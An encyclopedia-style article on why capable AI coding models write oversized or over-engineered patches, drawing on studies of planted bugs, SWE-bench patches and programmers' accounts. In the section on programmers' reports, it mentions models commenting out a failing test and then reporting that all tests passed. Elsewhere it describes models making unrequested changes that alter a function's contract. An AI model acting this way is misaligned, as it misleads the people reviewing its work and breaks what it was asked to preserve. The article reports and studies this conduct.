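# Over-engineering by capable AI models

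## What counts as over-engineering

Over-engineering means choosing a complex solution when a simpler one would meet the stated and reasonably foreseeable requirements equally well. Programmers have long complained about it in each other's work, and they now complain about it in code written by large language models too. When asked for a small change, a model often returns a long one with extra checks, options and fallbacks.

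In an example from Zhu, Lim and Kan's *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), a Python function has a boundary that is off by one, and changing a single line fixes it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines validated the inputs, converted the data to a particular numeric type, masked NaN entries (usually missing values) and recomputed a curve at a different set of points. Both repairs pass the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

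Zhu and colleagues conclude from the tests that the specification required none of the extra code. That is fair for their experiment, since they had put the bug into a working function themselves and knew the smallest repair. Outside an experiment, five tests check only some of what a function has to do. If users give the function measurements with gaps, the masking computes a number from the remaining points, while the one-line repair returns NaN. Which is better depends on whether those users want a number despite the gap or a NaN that shows it to them. Zhu and colleagues grant that such additions can be reasonable in open-ended programming, but object to them when the program is already nearly correct.

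### A comparison between two solutions

Length alone is therefore not enough to show that a solution is over-engineered. There must also be a second solution that meets the same requirements and is easier to check, run and change. Reviewers have to check the patch (the set of changed lines), running the program takes time, memory and money, and the next programmer has to change the code. Making one of these easier can make another harder. A cache, which stores earlier results for reuse, makes a program faster but harder to change, so it is over-engineering only if nobody needed the speed. The judgment is easy when the longer solution is worse in some of these respects and better in none. GPT-5.4's repair looks like one of these cases, as long as passing the five tests is the only requirement.

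Most disputes are about that list. It contains the behaviour someone asked for, but also the inputs that may arrive, the failures the program has to survive and the changes that someone will foreseeably request, and people seldom write those down. Take a function from a web shop:

```python
def order_total(price, quantity):
    if quantity < 1:
        raise ValueError("quantity must be at least 1")
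    return price * quantity
```

If this is a public interface, which any outside program can call, leaving out the two-line check would be a defect. An order for minus three items would produce a negative total, and the shop would owe the customer money.

Now suppose the function is a private helper, called by only one other function, which has already rejected every quantity below one. The same two-line check is now waste because it can never fire. A reader has to work out where a bad quantity could come from, and a programmer who later changes the rule, perhaps to allow returns, has to find and change it in two places.

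The case is less clear when the helper has one caller today but another team may start calling it next year. A cautious programmer keeps the check for that team's sake. Whether this is over-engineering depends on how likely the second caller is and how much damage a negative total would do, and two competent people who both understand the code can disagree about it.

### Essential and accidental complexity

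Some complexity no designer can remove. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, borrowed a distinction from Aristotle and divided the difficulties of software into essence and accidents. The essence is the conceptual construct itself: the data sets, the relationships among data items, the algorithms and the calls between functions, which stay the same however one represents them. Accidents are difficulties that attend the production of software today without being inherent in it. ("Accidental" here does not mean "by chance".)

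His main example is the high-level programming language. A programmer thinks in operations, data types and sequences, while the machine works with bits, registers and branches. A high-level language handles most of the machine-level detail for the programmer, and Brooks reported that most observers credited such languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He expected smaller gains from then on. If accidents take up a share *a* of all effort, removing them multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that the share was close to that.

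He also pointed to complexity that looks arbitrary but has to stay. Software must conform to human institutions and to other systems, each designed by different people, and redesigning the software alone cannot remove the complexity this adds. An ugly special case for a bank's thirty-year-old file format may be as necessary as the main calculation. Someone who reads the code but knows nothing about the bank will be tempted to call the special case over-engineered.

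Over-engineering only partly fits Brooks's idea of accidental complexity. A needless layer of wrappers is accidental complexity, though a designer chose it and no tool imposed it. Resampling a curve is different because it is real mathematics with its own concepts, and it would be essential to a problem that nobody had posed. Better languages and tools would not remove it. A reader has to know what the function is for to see that the resampling is unnecessary.

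### "You aren't gonna need it"

The best-known rule against building for imagined needs comes from Extreme Programming, a method in which teams deliver working software in small steps and test it constantly. C2 Wiki's *You Arent Gonna Need It* gives an early version of the rule, which is that programmers should implement things when they actually need them, "never when you just foresee that you need them". According to the page, a foreseen need usually either never arises or turns out to be different from what was expected. The page still allows for flexible code, but it rules out elaborate construction based on a guess. Ron Jeffries adds in *You're NOT gonna need it!* that if the guess is wrong, the programmer has wasted time writing the code and everyone else wastes time reading it.

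The software author Martin Fowler applies the rule to abstractions as well as features. He advises a team building a calculator for storm insurance not to add general machinery now so that it can price piracy risks later. He accepts abstraction, but one that makes the code harder to understand for today's requirements is "presumed guilty". According to InfoQ's (2015) summary of his argument, an unneeded feature wastes all the work that went into it. Even a feature that the team later needs delays other features that could have earned revenue if it is built too early, and it makes the rest of the software harder to modify and debug in the meantime. If the team built the right feature in the wrong way, they must also repair it.

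C2 Wiki's *Economics Of Yagni* compares the costs of generalising early and waiting. Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the costs of two features and *G* the cost of the general machinery that serves both. A team that generalises first spends *F*₁ + *G* now and *F*₂ later. A team that waits spends only *F*₁ now, and spends *G* if and when the second feature arrives. The page's case for waiting relies on the belief that generalising later costs no more than generalising early.

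That belief can be relaxed. Let *p* be the chance that the second feature ever arrives, *G*′ the cost of adding the machinery at that point, and *C* the cost of carrying it in the meantime. Waiting is the cheaper policy, on average, when

*p* × *G*′ < *G* + *C*.

Suppose a feature would take two days to build now or three days to build later, and there is a 30% chance it will be needed. Waiting takes 0.9 days of work on average, while building it now takes two days plus the work of maintaining it.

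By the same inequality, the rule fails when adding something later takes far more work than adding it now. *PAGNIs* (Willison, 2021), short for "probably are gonna need its", relays Luke Page's list of such exceptions, which includes logging, version numbers on an interface that other programs use, and a creation time on every record. Adding the creation time takes about a line of code today, but two years later it may be impossible to recover for the old records. The rule also covers only imagined requirements, not known ones, as Eric Hodges remarks in C2 Wiki's *You Are Gonna Need It*.

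In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Kent Beck reports his surprise at finding, in conversation with a model, that it did not understand the rule. He then published a model-written explanation intended for other models. According to that explanation, the rule is meant to avoid the cost of speculative structure, which is added before the feature that needs it, and not, as is commonly thought, the expense of writing code. In the sum, a machine that writes code almost for free lowers both *G* and *G*′, but this alone does not lower the carrying cost *C*.

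### Simple and robust

A program is simple if it has few parts, few connections between them and few paths through it. It is robust if, given bad input, a full disk or a network failure, it either carries on correctly or stops with a clear error. These are different properties, though people often treat them as opposites because robustness sometimes requires extra code. A program that saves a document by overwriting the old file is simple but fragile, because a power cut halfway through can destroy both versions. Writing to a temporary file and then renaming it over the old one takes about one more line and removes most of that risk.

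Extra code can also make problems harder to notice. In another of the repairs that Zhu and colleagues print, GPT-5.5 had to fix a function that counts words. It added exception handling and a hardcoded fallback list of stopwords, which are common words such as "the" that a count leaves out. With this fallback, the function keeps running when the proper list is missing, but it may then leave out different words than the user expects. That makes the function more robust for some users, but it is worse than a crash for a researcher who compares counts between two machines.

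In *Simplest Thing Reply From Ron Jeffries*, Jeffries answered a critic who called minimal programs flimsy. "Simple doesn't mean flimsy," he replied, because in Extreme Programming every object must pass its own tests and the whole system must pass the customer's. He conceded that the objects are barely functional, in that they do only what they have to do. On this view, robustness is a requirement like any other. If the program must survive a power cut, someone writes a test for that and the programmers build the simplest program that passes, though it may still fail in ways nobody thought to test.

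A small design can include defensive code (checks, exception handlers and fallbacks). *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits a codebase over many steps. The agent is named after the maxim "Keep it simple, stupid", and its core is roughly 2,900 lines long. It retries when a model provider reports a rate limit or a server error, up to a limit on consecutive failures, but it reports a failed login at once because trying the same password again would not help. Sen also credits the simple design with fewer bugs, but he bases this on his experience of building the system and offers no measurements.

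### Faults that resemble it

Over-editing means changing more of an existing program than a fix requires. The 60-line repair is both over-edited and over-engineered, but either fault can easily occur without the other. For example, a model that renames every variable while fixing a bug over-edits without making the program more complex. Over-engineering can also occur in a new program, where there is no existing code to edit, such as when a model builds a plug-in system for a single plug-in. Over-editing is easier to measure because a researcher can plant a bug and so know the smallest repair in advance. Much of the evidence on over-engineering is therefore, strictly speaking, evidence on over-editing.

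An oversized edit can also change what a program does without failing a test. When GPT-5.5 repaired a function that logs processor use, it changed the output from one record per line to a single JSON array (a structured list) written at the end. The repair passed the tests, but it would have broken a program that reads the log line by line.

A model can be long-winded without over-engineering. If it puts forty lines of comments above a one-line fix, the code is tedious to read, but the program has no more parts than before. Long reasoning is also distinct from over-engineering. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they may do this for pages and then change only one line.

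Under-design is the opposite fault, and it can be hard to distinguish from over-engineering by measures such as patch length. Suppose a function exports a report as a CSV file. A programmer adds a branch for JSON, then another for spreadsheets, until the function handles six formats in 300 lines and a change to any of them can break the rest. By the third format, the task needed a new structure with a separate writer for each format. A patch that introduces that structure is longer than one that adds another branch, but it is not over-engineering. *Economics Of Yagni* says that programmers build what they need now, "no more, and no less", and refactor as they go, which means reorganising code and removing duplication without changing what the code does. A team that builds only what it needs now but never refactors ends up with the 300-line function.

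### Counting complexity

Researchers who want a number for complexity often use one of two scores. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code, roughly its decision points plus one. Cognitive complexity, a score that G. Ann Campbell of the company SonarSource described, aims at how hard the code is to follow. It adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow, and further points when that break sits inside another. Here is a delivery fee, first with nested conditions:

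```python
def fee(order):
    if order.paid:                # cognitive +1
        if order.express:         # cognitive +2
            if order.heavy:       # cognitive +3
                return 20
    return 5
```

There are three decisions, so the cyclomatic complexity is 4. The cognitive complexity is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A flat version does exactly the same thing:

```python
def fee(order):
    if not order.paid:            # cognitive +1
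        return 5
    if not order.express:         # cognitive +1
        return 5
    if not order.heavy:           # cognitive +1
        return 5
    return 20
```

The cyclomatic complexity is still 4, but the cognitive complexity has dropped to 3. Nesting doesn't affect the cyclomatic score, which also overstates the difficulty of some easy code. A switch statement that picks one of twenty cases is easy to read from top to bottom and has a cognitive score of 1, but its cyclomatic score is about 21.

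Neither score reflects bad names or the effort of tracing a call through eight files. Splitting one function into ten tiny classes, each with a perfect score, can improve both scores while making the program as a whole harder to understand. The scores also don't depend on whether anyone needs the code. The quantity check in `order_total` raises each score by one whether it sits in the public interface, where it protects the shop, or in the private helper, where it can never fire. A rise in either score can therefore come from over-engineering, under-design or a new requirement that the programmer met sensibly.

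Zhu and colleagues tested how well cognitive complexity scores match developers' judgement. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs and chose the one in each pair that was easier to review. When the two scores differed, the majority favoured the repair with the lower score in 72.7% of decided cases. A measure of how much of the program each repair changed matched the majority's choice in 94.8%. The functions were short and the bugs tiny, which suits a measure of edit size. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a small difference in cognitive complexity alone is weak evidence that people would find one program worse than another.

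### How models are trained

Models acquire their coding habits through several kinds of training. They first learn by imitation. A model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, including code, and may then learn to copy a smaller set of good example answers. In preference training, people, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. For programming, developers also reward models for passing tests. The model writes several attempts at a task, a computer runs the tests, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely.

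Zhu and colleagues tried all three methods on a small model with four billion parameters. For imitation, they gave it the smallest repairs to copy. For preference training, they had it generate eight repairs of each faulty program, kept those that passed the tests, and marked the smallest edit as better than the largest. For test reward, they sampled sixteen repairs of each program and scored them by running the tests. Tests alone would give a one-line repair and a 60-line repair the same reward if both passed, so they subtracted a penalty for every edit beyond the smallest repair.

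## The view that capable models over-engineer by default

Some researchers and programmers hold that capable language models over-engineer unless told not to. In their view, the model finds the bug and is able to fix it in one line, but returns a larger, more elaborate change that nobody asked for. The usual way of scoring models misses this problem, because tests screen out wrong fixes but not oversized ones. The oversized fix goes into the program, and a reviewer has to work out what changed and whether it is safe.

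This view depends on showing that the extra code is unnecessary. That is hard for most programming tasks because nobody knows the shortest good answer. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by planting bugs themselves, and their experiment is the main evidence for the view.

### Bugs with a known smallest repair

They started from 400 problems in BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with working solutions and tests. They inserted one or two faults of fourteen possible kinds into each solution. A fault might change `<` to `<=`, swap `max` for `min`, shift an index by one or reverse a sort. They kept a faulty function only if it failed the original tests.

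The known repair undoes the fault. It changes one token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark) in half of the tasks and at most two in 92%, and it never touches more than two lines. The functions average ten executable lines, and the longest has 34. A model occasionally found a repair that changed fewer tokens, but the known repair is always very close to the shortest possible.

Zhu and colleagues gave each model the task description, the faulty function and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." They also told it to leave the function's signature, default arguments and documentation alone, but they didn't ask for a small change. They tested 50 configurations this way, often the same model with and without extended reasoning.

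### How they measured the excess

The main measure builds on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. Zhu and colleagues count these edits in tokens, after removing comments and differences in formatting, and divide by the number of tokens in the longer of the two programs. Call the result *d*. If *C* is the faulty function, *G* the known repair and *M* the model's repair, then

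excess edit distance = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*).

A hypothetical function has 100 tokens, close to the experiment's median of 102, and one of them is wrong. The known repair replaces that token, so *d*(*G*, *C*) = 1/100 = 0.01. A model that makes only that replacement has an excess of zero.

Suppose another model replaces the token and also inserts a 24-token check. It has made 25 edits and its program has 124 tokens, so *d*(*M*, *C*) = 25/124, or about 0.20, and the excess is about 0.19. This is close to the average of 0.195 over all 50 configurations. To reach an excess of 0.50 without changing the function's length, a model would have to replace 51 of the 100 tokens.

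Because this measures over-editing and not structure, Zhu and colleagues also report added cognitive complexity, which is the cognitive complexity of the model's repair minus that of the known repair. They compute both measures only on repairs that pass the tests, so a model gets no credit for a small edit that fixes nothing.

### Accurate models, large edits

These are some of the results for the plain request. "High" marks the setting with the most reasoning.

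| Model | Tasks passed | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 High | 86.3% | 0.097 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (reasoning) | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 High | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 High | 71.3% | 0.438 | 3.83 |

GPT-5.5 High repaired more than four-fifths of the functions, but its excess was four times that of Claude Opus 4.7 High. In the made-up 100-token function, GPT-5.5's average would be about 43 unneeded tokens and Claude's about eight. GPT-5.5 also added about one point of cognitive complexity per repair, equivalent to one extra condition, while Claude added that much about once in nine repairs.

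Zhu and colleagues write that the models seem to aim by default for a robust solution rather than the smallest local patch, and conclude that large edits are not simply a symptom of weak coding. Two other findings support this. GPT-5.4 repaired one bug with 60 new lines, while another model added a median of two. Every model received the same input, so the function itself can't explain the gap. And when the request included a clause about keeping the original code, the excess fell in all 50 configurations, so the models could make smaller repairs than they did without it.

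The same table only partly supports the word "default." No configuration averaged zero excess, but Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning came fairly close, at 0.06. The six largest averages all came from OpenAI models, while every Claude model from Sonnet 3.7 onwards averaged between 0.06 and about 0.15. The tendency is common among capable models, but its strength depends heavily on the developer, and Claude Opus 4.7 shows that a model can have a high pass rate with little excess.

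Some bugs lead to larger edits than others. Faults in slices, such as `x[1:n]` where `x[0:n]` was right, produced the largest average excess, 0.353, although the models fixed 87% of them. Inverted conditions produced the most added complexity, 1.46 points per repair. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these faults are ambiguous to the models. A wrong slice boundary may be a typing error, but it can also look like a sign that the function mishandles short or empty lists, and the model then changes how the function handles those lists as well as fixing the boundary. The slice figure warrants some caution because only three of the 400 tasks contain such a fault, though the calculation used 2,000 faulty programs made from the same functions.

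### What the extra code consists of

To find out what the models had added, Zhu and colleagues collected 10,000 repairs of those 2,000 programs from five leading models. Of these, 8,195 passed the tests, and 530 of those had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 proposed categories and then labelled each of the 530 without seeing which model had written it. A repair could fall into several categories.

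A made-up function can illustrate the common ones. It should return the three highest scores in a list, but it returns the three lowest:

```python
def top_three(scores):
    return sorted(scores)[:3]
```

The smallest repair adds `reverse=True` to the `sorted` call. Suppose the only test checks that `top_three([4, 9, 7, 1])` returns `[9, 7, 4]`. Each of the following repairs passes this test.

The most common category, in 64.2% of the large repairs, was defensive generalisation, which means adding broad validation, checks or fallbacks:

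```python
def top_three(scores):
    if scores is None:
        return []
    if not isinstance(scores, (list, tuple)):
        raise TypeError("scores must be a list or tuple")
    return sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:3]
```

The first check turns a caller's mistake into an empty result, which may show up much later as a blank page. The second rejects a set of scores that the original function accepted. In a real case from the experiment, GPT-5.5 had to fix a condition so that a function would accept numeric strings. It also added JSON parsing, separate handling for strings, lists and single values, checks for infinite numbers, and new plot labels.

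Almost as many repairs, 63.2%, contained a data-flow rewrite, in which the model solves the task afresh and discards the existing method:

```python
def top_three(scores):
    best = []
    for score in scores:
        best.append(score)
        best.sort(reverse=True)
        best = best[:3]
    return best
```

A reviewer who could have checked one changed argument now has to check an algorithm. DeepSeek V3.2 similarly replaced a simple aggregation with explicit dictionaries and loops in a function that counted fruit. However, a rewrite is not always more complicated than the original. `heapq.nlargest(3, scores)`, from Python's standard library, would replace the whole line and is arguably clearer, but by token count it would still be a larger edit than necessary.

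Contract drift, in 34.7%, means that the repaired function returns something different, has different side effects or alters data that belongs to its caller:

```python
def top_three(scores):
    scores.sort(reverse=True)
    return scores[:3]
```

This version returns the right answer but also reorders the caller's list. If another part of the program relies on the scores being in order of arrival, it will go wrong, and a test that checks only the returned value can't catch this. The repair is short and simple, so it isn't over-engineered, but it may well be the most dangerous of the examples here. GPT-5.5's change to the format of a processor log also belongs in this category.

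Feature accretion, found in 23.6% of cases, is the addition of unrequested polish, mostly to plots and reports. The made-up function might print a formatted league table before returning. In the experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 received a plotting function with the wrong number of samples and a wrong index. It corrected both, but also drew a new figure with scatter points, a theoretical curve, lines for the mean and standard deviation, a legend and a grid. The remaining category, at only 3.2%, is adding fallbacks for missing resources, as GPT-5.5 did with a built-in list of stopwords.

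GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs itself, and it tends to write more defensive code than the other models. Without its repairs, the share with defensive generalisation falls from 64.2% to 53.0%, which implies that about 81% of GPT-5.5's large repairs had it. Five models, including GPT-5.5, then labelled a separate sample of 500 repairs. They agreed closely on which repairs added features but only moderately on which had contract drift, so the contract drift figure is the least certain.

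The 530 repairs are also at the extreme end and make up about 6% of those that passed. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the other passing repairs as well. Weighting the published shares by group size shows that about a quarter of all passing repairs contained defensive additions, about an eighth contained extra features, and just over half received no label. For these five models, elaborate repairs are therefore frequent but not typical.

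### Human judgement of the repairs

A token count doesn't measure whether people mind the extra code. The three developers who judged ease of review for Zhu and colleagues also judged which repair in each of the 100 pairs was more faithful to the original, with the models' names and scores hidden. The majority chose the repair with the smaller excess in 96.9% of decided cases. The developers were unanimous about faithfulness in 89 pairs and about ease of review in 77. They were volunteers who knew the researchers personally, but because the scores were hidden, they had little opportunity to favour the measure.

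Those comparisons show that developers find smaller repairs easier to review, but not that the longer ones contain unnecessary edits. In a separate audit, one annotator reviewed 100 passing repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear. Excluding the unclear ones gives 79 out of 96, or 82.3% (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%).

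This is good support for the claim that very large repairs are usually wasteful, but it also means that roughly one in six was a reasonable fix that the measure counted as excess. The interval accounts only for the chance involved in drawing 100 repairs, not for the possibility that another annotator might judge them differently. Programmers disagree most about whether a check is useless or sensible.

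### A task that favours small changes

In this experiment, the smallest fix is correct by design. Zhu and colleagues took a solution they assumed was correct and broke it, so any change beyond undoing the damage counts as excess. A model that also repaired a weakness in the original solution, such as a missing check for an empty file, would get a worse score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that faults injected into single functions are simpler than bugs in real projects, which often involve several files.

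The models also had less information than a programmer normally has. They saw one function without the code that calls it, so they couldn't tell whether `scores` might ever be `None`. A careful person in that position might add a check too. The request may also have encouraged additions, because "fix and complete my function" suggests that something is missing, while "fix the bug" would not. These conditions don't explain why one model inserts two lines and another 60, since both received the same prompt. But the average excess might be smaller if the request were different or the models could see the rest of the program.

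A little evidence suggests that the habit extends beyond planted bugs. On single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, a small Qwen3 model without special training had an average excess of 0.114. But it repaired only 7.4% of these bugs, so the average covers only a few easy cases.

### Patches to whole codebases

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined work closer to everyday programming. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported problems from real Python projects, each with the patch that developers wrote to fix it. A coding agent working on these problems can search the whole project and see where a function's inputs come from. They included only tasks where the agent's patch passed the tests. They removed new files, test files and anything not written in Python from both the agent's and the developers' patches, then divided the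 length of the agent's patch by the length of the developers' patch. The result is the "bloat ratio", which is 1.6 if the agent writes 320 characters where the developers wrote 200.

For every model in the study, more than 15% of the successful patches had a ratio above 1.5. The cleaning removes the scripts that agents often leave behind after reproducing a bug, which is fair to the agents. But it also removes any needless new module that an agent put in its own file, so the comparison can miss some of the most elaborate designs.

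To find out why patches were longer, Wang and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, read every successful patch that exceeded the human one and assign one or more of five causes:

| Cause | Example | Share of longer patches |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | An explicit loop where a built-in function would do | About 60% |
| Scope creep | Reformatting code or adding unrequested behaviour | 50–65% |
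| Overly defensive | Error handling that the human patch lacks | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | Comments on obvious code | 20–30% |
| Over-engineered | New classes, options or wrappers that the fix doesn't need | About 10% |

This counts against the strong form of the view. If over-engineering means needless architecture, it affected only about one in ten of the longer patches. Wordiness, the most common cause, makes the code longer without changing its logic. A broader definition that includes needless checks and unrequested features would give a higher figure, but we can't work out how much higher from the published shares, because one patch can have several causes and scope creep also covers harmless changes such as the order of imports.

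Defensive code seems much rarer in Wang and colleagues' sample than in the 530 large repairs that Zhu and colleagues labelled, where its share was 64%. Much of the difference arises because Zhu and colleagues picked the most excessive repairs, while Wang and colleagues included any patch longer than the human one. Among all the single-function repairs with any excess, the defensive share works out at about 36%. The rest of the gap may come from different models or judges, or from the agents' ability to read the surrounding code.

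The judging method biases the results towards finding fault. Both judges had to assume that the human patch was minimal and optimal, and to name at least one cause for every longer patch. If an agent handled an error that the human developer had overlooked, the judges had no category for a justified addition and would probably have called it overly defensive.

Wang and colleagues also provide evidence that patches can pass the tests and still differ greatly from the human patch. They asked the same two judges whether each successful patch behaved differently from the human one, ignoring style, comments and logging. Both judges found at least one difference in 57% of the patches, and the share was above half for every model. About a third of patches differed on ordinary inputs and about a third on unusual ones. More than 10% made unrelated changes to behaviour, but around 20% left out something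 that the human patch did, so agents that write too much code in some places can still omit things elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note that a difference is not necessarily an error, because a bug report often allows more than one solution. The judges again had to treat the human patch as correct, even if they disagreed with it.

### What programmers report

Prominent programmers have made similar complaints. Their accounts come from their own work and include no counts or comparisons, but they cover longer projects than the experiments do.

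The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described agent-written code as "very bloaty", with a lot of copying and pasting and "awkward abstractions that are brittle". In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach also quotes him as saying that the code works but is "just really gross". In an earlier post, which Agentpedia reproduces in a guide to coding agents, Karpathy complained that models overcomplicate programs and the interfaces between them, leave dead code behind, and may write a thousand lines where a hundred would do.

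His complaint carries some weight because he is not hostile to the technology. He once found coding agents unhelpful for his own project, nanochat, though Willison quotes him praising them for boilerplate, the routine code that occurs often on the internet. He later changed his mind. He made the remark about bloat in a podcast where he also said that people who use agents well can become far more than ten times as productive, according to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*.

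George Hotz, who runs comma.ai and tinygrad, has been much harsher, but he mainly objects to broken code rather than complexity. In his blog post *The Eternal Sloptember*, he wrote that agents cannot program and that their output is broken in a way that is "getting harder and harder to detect". According to The Decoder, he reached this opinion after six months of trying various models and tools, and he cites models that comment out a failing test and then report that all the tests passed. This example supports the claim that passing tests can conceal bad work, but it is weak evidence about whether the work is too complex, since commenting out a test is a very simple change.

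In a February 2026 programming stream, Hotz also complained of duplication and unnecessary fallback functions in code that an agent had written, according to a summary in WordSpike's *George Hotz* (2026). He kept using the agent under close supervision. Augment Code, which sells its own coding agent, describes a later essay in which he partly withdrew the earlier post and accepted that language models are useful for programming, but still doubted that the gains are as large as vendors claim.

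## The view that most of the extra code is needed or wanted

Some researchers accept that coding agents write longer patches than people do, but doubt that the extra lines are waste. A patch may be long because it includes a test for the bug, a note in the documentation or handling for a case that the bug report only implies. Reviewers often ask for these things when they are missing. A count of changed lines shows how much a reviewer has to read, but not whether the project would be worse off without the extra lines.

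Comparisons with developers' patches can also overstate how much extra code agents write. SWE-bench stores the developers' fix separately from the tests they wrote for it. If a developer changes 10 lines of code and adds 15 lines of tests, and an agent does exactly the same, the agent's patch is two and a half times as long as the developer's fix alone. Wang and colleagues avoided this by removing test files from both patches.

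The main evidence for this view comes from *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), by the Microsoft researchers Goel, Steenhoek and Hu. They broke 7,660 successful patches into pieces to find out which pieces the task needed. They used Copilot CLI, a coding agent made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, with 18 models from four companies. Of the patches, 6,728 fix problems in SWE-bench Verified. The other 932 come from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, mostly requests for new features, in five programming languages.

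### Removing one block at a time

The method starts from the agent's trajectory, a log of its actions and their results. Goel and colleagues replay the edits on a fresh copy of the project and record which step last changed each line. They drop any trajectory whose replay does not exactly reproduce the submitted patch, which excluded 3.3% of trajectories on SWE-bench Verified.

They then split the finished patch into blocks, each a run of changed lines in one file. Runs separated by at most one unchanged line count as a single block, and so does a whole new file. They sort the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and edits that touch only comments or formatting. They also trace each block to the latest step that changed any of its lines, and label that step as debugging, fixing or cleaning up. Two fixed rules cover the obvious cases, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol labels the rest.

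Next they take out one block, leave the rest of the patch in place and rerun the task's tests. If a test now fails, the block was needed. If every test still passes, they count it as unneeded. They put the block back and repeat this for the next one. The score for a patch is

code necessity = code blocks whose removal makes a test fail ÷ all code blocks.

A hypothetical patch with five blocks is meant to stop a web shop's checkout page from crashing when a customer leaves the voucher field blank. The task's tests cover only that case.

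| Block | Change | Tests after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds a small function, `is_blank` | Fail, because block 2 calls it |
| 2 | `checkout` skips the voucher lookup if the field is blank | Fail, because the crash returns |
| 3 | `refund` skips the lookup in the same way | Pass, because no test tries a refund |
| 4 | `find_voucher` returns `None` for an unknown code, where it used to raise an error | Pass |
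| 5 | Adds a test for a blank voucher | Pass |

Four of the blocks are code and two of those are needed, so the code necessity is 2/4 = 0.5. This score leaves out block 5, which is the agent's test. SWE-bench restores the project's test files before it grades a patch, so removing an agent's test almost never changes the result. Including the test would make the score 2/5 = 0.4.

Goel and colleagues originally planned to count every block, but switched to code alone after a trial with two models showed that most of the extra edits were tests. When all blocks are counted, the agents average only 0.472 on SWE-bench Verified, so their good results below depend on not counting added tests as excess.

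### What the extra lines were

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines outside test files as the developers did. For code alone, the ratio was 0.86. The ratio for whole patches was higher, with a median of 2.33 and a range of 0.94 to 5.10 across models, but it compares everything the agents changed, including tests, with the developers' fix without its tests.

The table below breaks down the extra edits, which are the added tests and all blocks that the task's tests did not require.

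| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extra edits that are tests | 61% | 26% |
| Share that are code | 21% | 58% |
| Share that are documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Code necessity, agents | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| Code necessity, developers | 0.864 | 0.785 |

On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the code blocks in an average agent's patch could be removed without a test failing, compared with about 14% for the developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no clear difference. The three that left more were all versions of Google's Gemini Flash. Goel and colleagues also tried three other agent programs with a few of the models and got almost the same scores, so the result does not seem to be specific to Copilot CLI.

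DeepSWE supports the view less well. When the task is to build a feature, most of the extra edits are code, and the patches contain about six times as many blocks. The agents' small lead in the table also disappears when each model is compared with the developers on the tasks it solved, leaving an average gap of half a point in the developers' favour, which is too small to matter. Unlike in SWE-bench Verified, the models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

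Little of the unneeded code was left over from the agent's experiments. Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, only 154 came from debugging steps, while 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing its fix. Agents seem to clean up their scratch work and leave the code they meant to submit.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether size is a good guide to excess. They assumed that a developer would probably not have written code blocks that fell outside every function the developers had changed, and they measured how well size and the removal test picked out such blocks. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, block size scored 0.478 and the removal test scored 0.718. This is good evidence that size is a poor measure, at least for single blocks. The removal test is also far from perfect, since more than half of the blocks it flagged were inside functions that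 the developers had changed.

Code necessity also misses some over-engineering, because it measures whether the patch still works without a block, not whether a simpler block would have done the same job. If a model writes 40 consecutive lines where one would do, they form a single block. Removing it brings the bug back, so the patch gets a perfect score. A needless class and the calls that go through it can also score perfectly, because removing either breaks the program.

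Half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's have only one code block, which guarantees them a score of 1. Among patches with several code blocks, the average scores drop to about 0.75 for agents and 0.73 for developers. The median model changed fewer lines of code than the developers did, which offers some reassurance that models don't often write 40 lines of code in place of one.

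### The value of the added tests

Most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified are tests, so the view depends heavily on whether those tests are any good. Goel and colleagues examined this with mutation testing, which involves planting small artificial bugs to see which tests detect them. They planted 1,962 bugs in agent-written patches for 271 tasks, one at a time, by changing constants, swapping operators and deleting statements. A bug counted as caught if it made a previously passing test fail.

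| Tests | Bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files that the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests that the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The task's own tests | 77.1% |

The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs (5.2% of the total) that the task's tests missed. A project that accepted these tests would be better protected against later mistakes.

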